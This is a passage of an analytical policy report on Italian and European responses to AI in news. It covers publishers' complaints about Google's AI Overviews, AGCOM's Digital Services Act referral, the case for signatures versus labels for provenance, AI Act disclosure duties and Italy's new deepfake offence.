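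The broadcasters' association, Confindustria Radio Televisioni, welcomed the law in an October 2025 statement, *Marano, CRTV* (2025), but said the government still needed to deal with copyright in the decrees that would follow.

### AI answers in search

Publishers' most urgent dispute since then has been with Google over its search engine. AI Overviews, a box of AI-written text above the search results, appeared in Italy in March 2025, and Google later added a conversational version called AI Mode. Both retrieve and cite web pages, which makes their sources easier to trace, but publishers complain that readers no longer click through to their sites.

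FIEG complained to AGCOM about Google on 16 October 2025, calling it a "traffic killer". European publishers were organising similar complaints in other countries, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. FIEG argued that the usual opt-outs did not work, because a newspaper that refused to let Google use its articles in AI answers without payment risked disappearing from ordinary search results as well. Few newspapers can do without being visible on Google, so the right to refuse was of little practical use.

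In December, FIEG joined book publishers and broadcasters in appealing to the government and parliament, complaining that technology companies were exploiting their content with little or no regard for copyright (Pekic (2025), in *Italian media alarmed over Big Tech role*).

Google answered AGCOM's questions in January 2026 but maintained that the regulator had no legal basis for many of them. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) sets out the reply. Google described the two functions as a natural development of search that relies on the same ranking systems, and said that AI Overviews do not appear for every query. It argued that the links in the answers help people discover material they would otherwise miss and still send publishers valuable visits. It also said that in December 2025 it had begun a pilot programme of commercial partnerships with news publishers around the world.

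AGCOM was not persuaded. It accepted that data from FIEG and the federation of Catholic weeklies showed users had become significantly less likely to visit the original sites. Both organisations have a stake in the result, and the decision gives no figure for the decline. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Google offered only general assurances about the value of its traffic, when click numbers would have been more convincing. AGCOM also objected that people receive the AI answers with ordinary search without choosing them, and that smaller publishers might drop out of the answers altogether.

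On 29 April 2026 AGCOM referred the case to the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, as Germany's regulator had already done. One commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the referral. She complained that AGCOM was taking on a "protectionist role in the interests of publishers", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Her objection has some force. The act is supposed to protect the public from systemic risks such as a loss of media pluralism, and a fall in publishers' income is evidence of that risk only if it leaves readers with fewer or poorer sources. AGCOM's worry about small publishers is the better argument.

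At the same meeting, AGCOM decided to set up permanent talks between Google, other platforms and publishers on copyright and fair compensation (Biondi (2026), in *Google, Agcom takes AI search to the EU Commission*). These talks may matter more for payment than the referral. If the European Commission found a breach of the Digital Services Act, it could order changes and impose fines, but the fines would not go to newspapers. In a report to parliament in July, AGCOM's president warned again that AI could reduce visits to news sites. Zazoom's *L’IA impoverisce l’informazione pluralismo a rischio Giganti web paghino gli editori* (2026) presented the report as a call for web giants to pay publishers.

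The European Commission is also examining Google's AI answers under competition law. Since FIEG's complaint, Google has introduced an opt-out specifically for AI search. In the summer of 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with replies due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). It asked whether they planned to use it and which commercial considerations affected their decision (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*).

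Withdrawing from AI answers is difficult commercially. If our newspaper withdraws its hospital investigation, Google can still answer the question from a rival's follow-up story. The newspaper loses its citation, and the reader probably still doesn't click. Each publisher may therefore stay in, even though all would do better by leaving together. This is another reason to take the commission's idea of collective licences seriously.

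None of this has yet produced a ruling on AI answers. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google 460 million euros over its treatment of other services in search, but that decision did not cover AI Overviews (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). FIEG had pointed to France as a country where firm regulation had kept AI Overviews out. Google launched the feature there on 22 July, and by the end of October five French publishers' groups had added evidence to the European investigation, which can lead to fines of up to 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

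### Barachini's position from 2023 to 2026

Barachini has sought much the same result throughout, but by different means. In 2023 he wanted the commission to prepare for a copyright law. After the Senate first approved the AI bill, he cited it as proof that the government was defending copyright "in all sectors". In the same remarks, published in Italpress' *IA*, he supported both the recognition of publishers' rights and the campaign by SIAE, the authors' and composers' collecting society.

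By June 2026, with the law in force and the Luxembourg ruling supporting his position, Barachini was talking mainly about negotiations. Zazoom's *Barachini* (2026) reports that he described a "turning point" in the talks between publishers and platforms. He also called for agreements to be made easier and said that "we must overcome the opacity" of the large platforms (Il Messaggero's *Equo compenso, l'appello di Barachini*). The register would have addressed that opacity. Platforms already have to disclose the data relevant to fair compensation, but Italy has no comparable duty for companies that train models.

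On 21 October 2026, Barachini called for payment for the content that AI uses (Italpress' *Editoria, stop allo strapotere dei colossi tecnologici* (2026)). Publishers and broadcasters made similar demands that week at a joint event in Rome, on behalf of industries worth 13.2 billion euros (Spot and Web's *Editori, radio e TV fanno fronte comune* (2026)). A general requirement to pay for use would go well beyond the law that Barachini had promoted. Under Law 132/2025, a developer with lawful access to a newspaper's article can still train on it for free, unless the newspaper has opted out.

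## Helping readers tell authentic news from fabricated material

Barachini had also asked the commission to defend original journalism and the principle that someone is accountable for what a newspaper prints. Readers can only hold someone accountable if they know where a story came from, and AI makes that harder to know. There are two main ways to help them. The makers and users of AI systems can label the systems' output, or publishers can certify what they published.

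A label warns people about the item that might fool them, even if they know nothing about its publisher. But it works only if whoever made the fake is honest, or at least used a tool whose label they can't remove. Certification depends on news organisations, which have good reason to take part, but most of what people see online would stay uncertified.

### Why the commission leaned towards signatures

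The commission supported both approaches in its 2024 report but thought identifying AI-made content was much harder. People easily mistake it for human work, and researchers had only recently begun to offer solutions. The commission cited a proposal by Knott and colleagues that would make companies build a detection mechanism into a generative model before releasing it. This requirement would cover companies that obey it, but not somebody running an older model on their own computer. Ruben Razzante argues in Intelligentia's *Algoritmi, diritti e democrazia* that tools for spotting manipulated news develop much more slowly than the platforms that spread it.

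The commission recommended a standard certificate for human-made journalism, based on digital signatures. The publisher's software computes a "fingerprint" of the article, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma. The publisher signs this fingerprint with a secret key. A reader's software then computes the fingerprint again and uses the publisher's public key to check that it matches the signed one. A time stamp records that the fingerprint existed at a certain moment.

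The commission considered blockchain one of the most promising ways to keep these records, because it is very hard to forge and keeps entries in chronological order. The Italian news agency ANSA had already experimented with ANSA check, which uses a blockchain to certify that a story came from the agency. In the United States, Fox Corporation had released a test version of a similar system, Verify, which also lets publishers set conditions for AI companies that want their content. The commission also mentioned C2PA, a technical standard for attaching signed information about a file's origin and later edits. It thought C2PA was well advanced but had limits, including in cybersecurity. Another limit is that a screenshot of a photo doesn't keep the information attached to the original.

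Blockchain is probably the least important part of this. It stops people from quietly changing an entry, but it can't show that the entry was correct, and an ordinary time-stamping service can do much the same job.

The commission also confused watermarks with signatures. It called its certificate a "watermark", but a watermark is a pattern inside the content itself and may survive some editing, whereas a signature becomes invalid after any change. It hoped the certificate would distinguish human work from AI work, but a signature can't do that, because a publisher can sign an article that a chatbot wrote.

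### A signed article beside a deepfake

In November 2025 a deepfake video showed an angry crowd chasing Stefania Proietti, the president of the Umbria region. According to Creatori di Futuro, a politician made the video, and other deepfakes have targeted politicians on all sides.

If a news agency had responded with a signed article stating that no such chase took place, the signature would show that the agency had published those exact words, and the time stamp would show when. Neither would show that the agency was right, because the signature would be just as valid if its reporter had trusted a dishonest source.

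The 2024 report, for example, has a digital signature and time stamp that let anyone verify who issued it and when, but it still contains the mistake about negotiated payment for text and data mining.

The video would have no publisher's signature, but that proves little, because a passer-by's phone footage of a real chase wouldn't have one either. The forger could also sign the fake, since anyone can create a key.

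Signatures help most when a forger uses someone else's name. If the fake had carried the agency's logo, a reader could have checked and found that the agency had never signed it. The commission compared this to checking a banknote for its distinctive marks. But people distrust a banknote without the marks because every genuine one has them. Readers can't distrust unsigned news for the same reason unless almost every honest source signs.

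Certification could also harm free expression if platforms began to favour signed material, because small outlets and eyewitnesses without a signature would lose readers, however accurate they were. The commission's proposal partly addresses this by allowing journalists to sign their own work independently. That would work if signing keys were cheap and available to everyone, but less well if an official body had to decide who counts as an "information professional", the commission's term for those who would sign.

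### What readers told the pollsters

To show that the public wanted help, the commission cited a survey of a representative sample of Italian adults, which the polling company BVA Doxa carried out from 17 to 20 January 2024. Most of the figures combine "very" and "fairly" answers.

| Survey result | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Aware that false news circulates | 97% |
| Would like to know how to verify news | 89% |
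| Think AI could make false news harder to spot | 87% |
| Think AI could help check the quality of information | 65% |
| Trust television and radio | 61% |
| Trust the press | 55% |
| Trust the internet | 44% |
| Trust social networks | 23% |

The survey is reasonable evidence that Italians were worried and that most saw both a danger and a use in AI. It is much weaker evidence that they would use a verification tool. Only a third were very interested in learning how to verify news, though this rose to 41 per cent among graduates, and people who tell a pollster they are interested may not act on it. The survey also didn't test whether people who know that false news exists can tell which stories are false.

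Signatures are also limited by how much readers trust newspapers. A newspaper's signature reassures people who trust newspapers, but almost half of adults did not say they did. It would prove to those adults that the story came from a newspaper, but they would still doubt the source.

Respondents also supported a "stable alliance" of citizens, institutions and the media for reliable information, which 95 per cent called necessary and 92 per cent urgent. Few people would oppose something so vague, so these figures are weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

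### The request to platforms before elections

The commission asked platforms to adopt effective policies against manipulated text, audio and video meant to influence public opinion. It cited the coming elections, and the European Parliament vote of June 2024 was less than three months away. The commission set no deadline or penalty and had no power to impose either.

The commission's request mostly added political pressure, because much of what it wanted was already in European rules. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections and civic debate. In June 2022, 34 signatories, including the main platforms, had also presented a voluntary code on disinformation with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, such as cutting off advertising income from disinformation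 and working with fact-checkers.

The commission recognised that speed matters, because a false story does its damage while it is spreading. This is a serious problem for risk assessments and codes. If a deepfake appears two days before a vote, a careful investigation will probably finish after the count. The act also lets anybody report illegal content to a platform, and the platform must decide promptly. However, a false story about a politician is not always illegal.

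### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that make generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The article also requires organisations and people who use AI professionally to disclose any deepfake they make. For an obviously satirical or artistic work, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it, which partly answers the objection that labels would restrict free expression.

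Publishers must also disclose AI-made text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption doesn't cover deepfake pictures or videos.

There is a good case for this exemption. Readers can complain to or sue a publisher that takes responsibility for an article, even if AI wrote the first draft. If every article with some AI help carried the same label, readers might stop noticing it. But readers may still want to know when AI was used, and an editor's hurried glance at a long article could pass for human review.

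The Order of Journalists' code of conduct, in force since June 2025, goes further than the AI Act. It binds only members of the profession, who must disclose their use of AI in producing text, images and sound, and remain responsible for the result. An Italian journalist may therefore have to disclose AI use in an article that the publisher can leave unlabelled under European law.

The rules are weakest against the people most likely to deceive. The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a determined forger can look for a tool that adds no mark. Labels are more useful for the large amount of synthetic material made by people who are not trying to hide that it is synthetic.

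The duties in article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the act that year gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

### The labelling article that disappeared

Article 23 of the government's 2024 bill would have required a visible label, such as the letters "IA", on news content from television and radio services if AI had generated or altered it so that false information looked real. AGCOM would have written the detailed rules.

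The Senate dropped the article. The Camera dei deputati's *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari* (2025) summarises the 28 articles of the version that reached the Chamber in April 2025, and none of them deals with labelling. The article was probably dropped because it overlapped with the AI Act. In November 2024, the European Commission had raised concerns about parts of the bill that duplicated the European rules. Under Article 3, the final law, Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

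Barachini had said that the bill took three subjects from the commission's report, including transparency about AI-made content, but the article on transparency was dropped during the bill's first reading. Readers probably lost little, because the AI Act covers most of what the article did. AGCOM, the media regulator, lost more, since the article would have given it a direct role in labelling AI-made news.

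Article 4 of Law 132/2025 sets out the principle that the use of AI in information must not harm media freedom and pluralism, freedom of expression, or the objectivity, completeness, impartiality and fairness of information. The article sets no penalty and doesn't explain how to measure impartiality, so its main use may be to guide courts and later legislation.

### The deepfake offence

Parliament was much more specific about criminal law. Article 26 of Law 132/2025 added an offence to the criminal code, article 612-quater, for spreading AI-made or AI-altered content unlawfully. A prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

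- The accused passed on, published or otherwise spread images, video or voices that somebody had falsified or altered with AI.
- The person harmed had not consented.
- The material was capable of deceiving people about whether it was genuine.
- Spreading it caused that person unjust harm.

The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but they can act on their own initiative in some cases, including when a public authority is targeted because of its functions.

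These elements protect a good deal of satire. A video of a minister riding a dragon, for example, is unlikely to deceive anyone. Realistic satire is harder to judge, particularly after someone reposts it without the original caption. The offence also doesn't cover text, so a fabricated article full of invented quotations would have to fall under another law, such as the one on defamation.

Article 26 also raises the penalty for the older offence of using violence, threats or deception to stop people exercising a political right or to make them exercise it against their will. If the deception uses AI, the sentence is two to six years. The higher penalty could apply to a cloned voice that gives voters the wrong polling date. It would be much harder to apply to a deepfake that only makes a candidate look bad, because a prosecutor would have to show that it changed how somebody voted.

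A trial will rarely finish in time to help a candidate. The new offence may be more useful in the short term because it makes some deepfakes illegal content, which victims can report under the Digital Services Act. The platform then has to decide whether to remove the video, and it can do that long before a court reaches a verdict.

### Barachini on human control

In a Quotidiano.net video on 26 November 2026, Barachini called AI an exceptional tool but said human control was "necessary" in news (quoted in Zazoom's *Ai Barachini Pcm*, 2026). He described the spread of false or distorted content as a real risk to democracy. He has held the underlying view for years, but he has changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about who should act on it.

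At a hearing on the European Media Freedom Act in March 2023, Barachini named AI as one of the new areas to regulate. That November, he wanted Europe to approve its rules before the European Parliament dissolved for elections. He called human creativity the main barrier against AI, according to VareseNews (2023). A year later, at a conference that Adnkronos (2024) held in Rome, he also spoke about Italian law. In a video on Dailymotion, he said that the government's bill would stop technology from straying into manipulating information. He hoped parliament would pass the bill by the end of 2024, but it did not do so until September 2025.

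When it did pass, he thanked Benanti and the other members for an analysis that they "continue to carry forward" as the technology changes, AGI (2025) reported. The commission kept working after its 2024 report. In late July 2026 it heard AGCOM's president, Giacomo Lasorella, according to a Prima Comunicazione item listed by Zazoom. Barachini named pluralism and responsibility as the main issues. The hearing filled the most obvious gap in the commission's original list of witnesses, but it came more than two years after the recommendations.

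By September 2026 Barachini was calling for global rules and an agreement among the major countries, Zazoom reported. This aim is sensible because the technology crosses borders, but it is the one an Italian undersecretary for publishing can do least to achieve. Two days later he warned that disinformation could affect the data that AI systems use (Zazoom's *Quando la disinformazione entra nei dati dell' intelligenza artificiale* (2026)). The commission had made a similar point in 2024, noting that developers train models partly on information that nobody has certified. Provenance marking could help developers find established publishers, but propaganda sites can also sign their articles.

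In Catania in October, he called for innovation with transparency, shared responsibility and constant human control (Italpress' *IA, Barachini* (2026)). He did not say in these remarks what a newsroom would have to do. The AI Act's exemption for edited text comes closest to a working rule, since it lets publishers leave AI-written news unlabelled only if a human has reviewed it.

On 24 November 2026, Barachini warned that manipulated content on international platforms could affect election results (Zazoom's *Informazione Barachini* (2026)). He was speaking at a French embassy event in Rome about foreign interference and the 2027 votes in European democracies. The same day, he told Adnkronos that the press had noticed some of AI's risks early and responded with "certified, authoritative" information, as Zazoom reports.

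ANSA's experiment partly justifies the word "certified", but one agency's scheme doesn't show that the press as a whole certifies its work. Barachini was speaking on the sidelines of a meeting between FIEG's publishers and members of parliament who had proposed more support for the industry in the budget, a natural occasion for praise. A repeat of the BVA Doxa survey could help establish whether readers find the press more authoritative than they did in January 2024.
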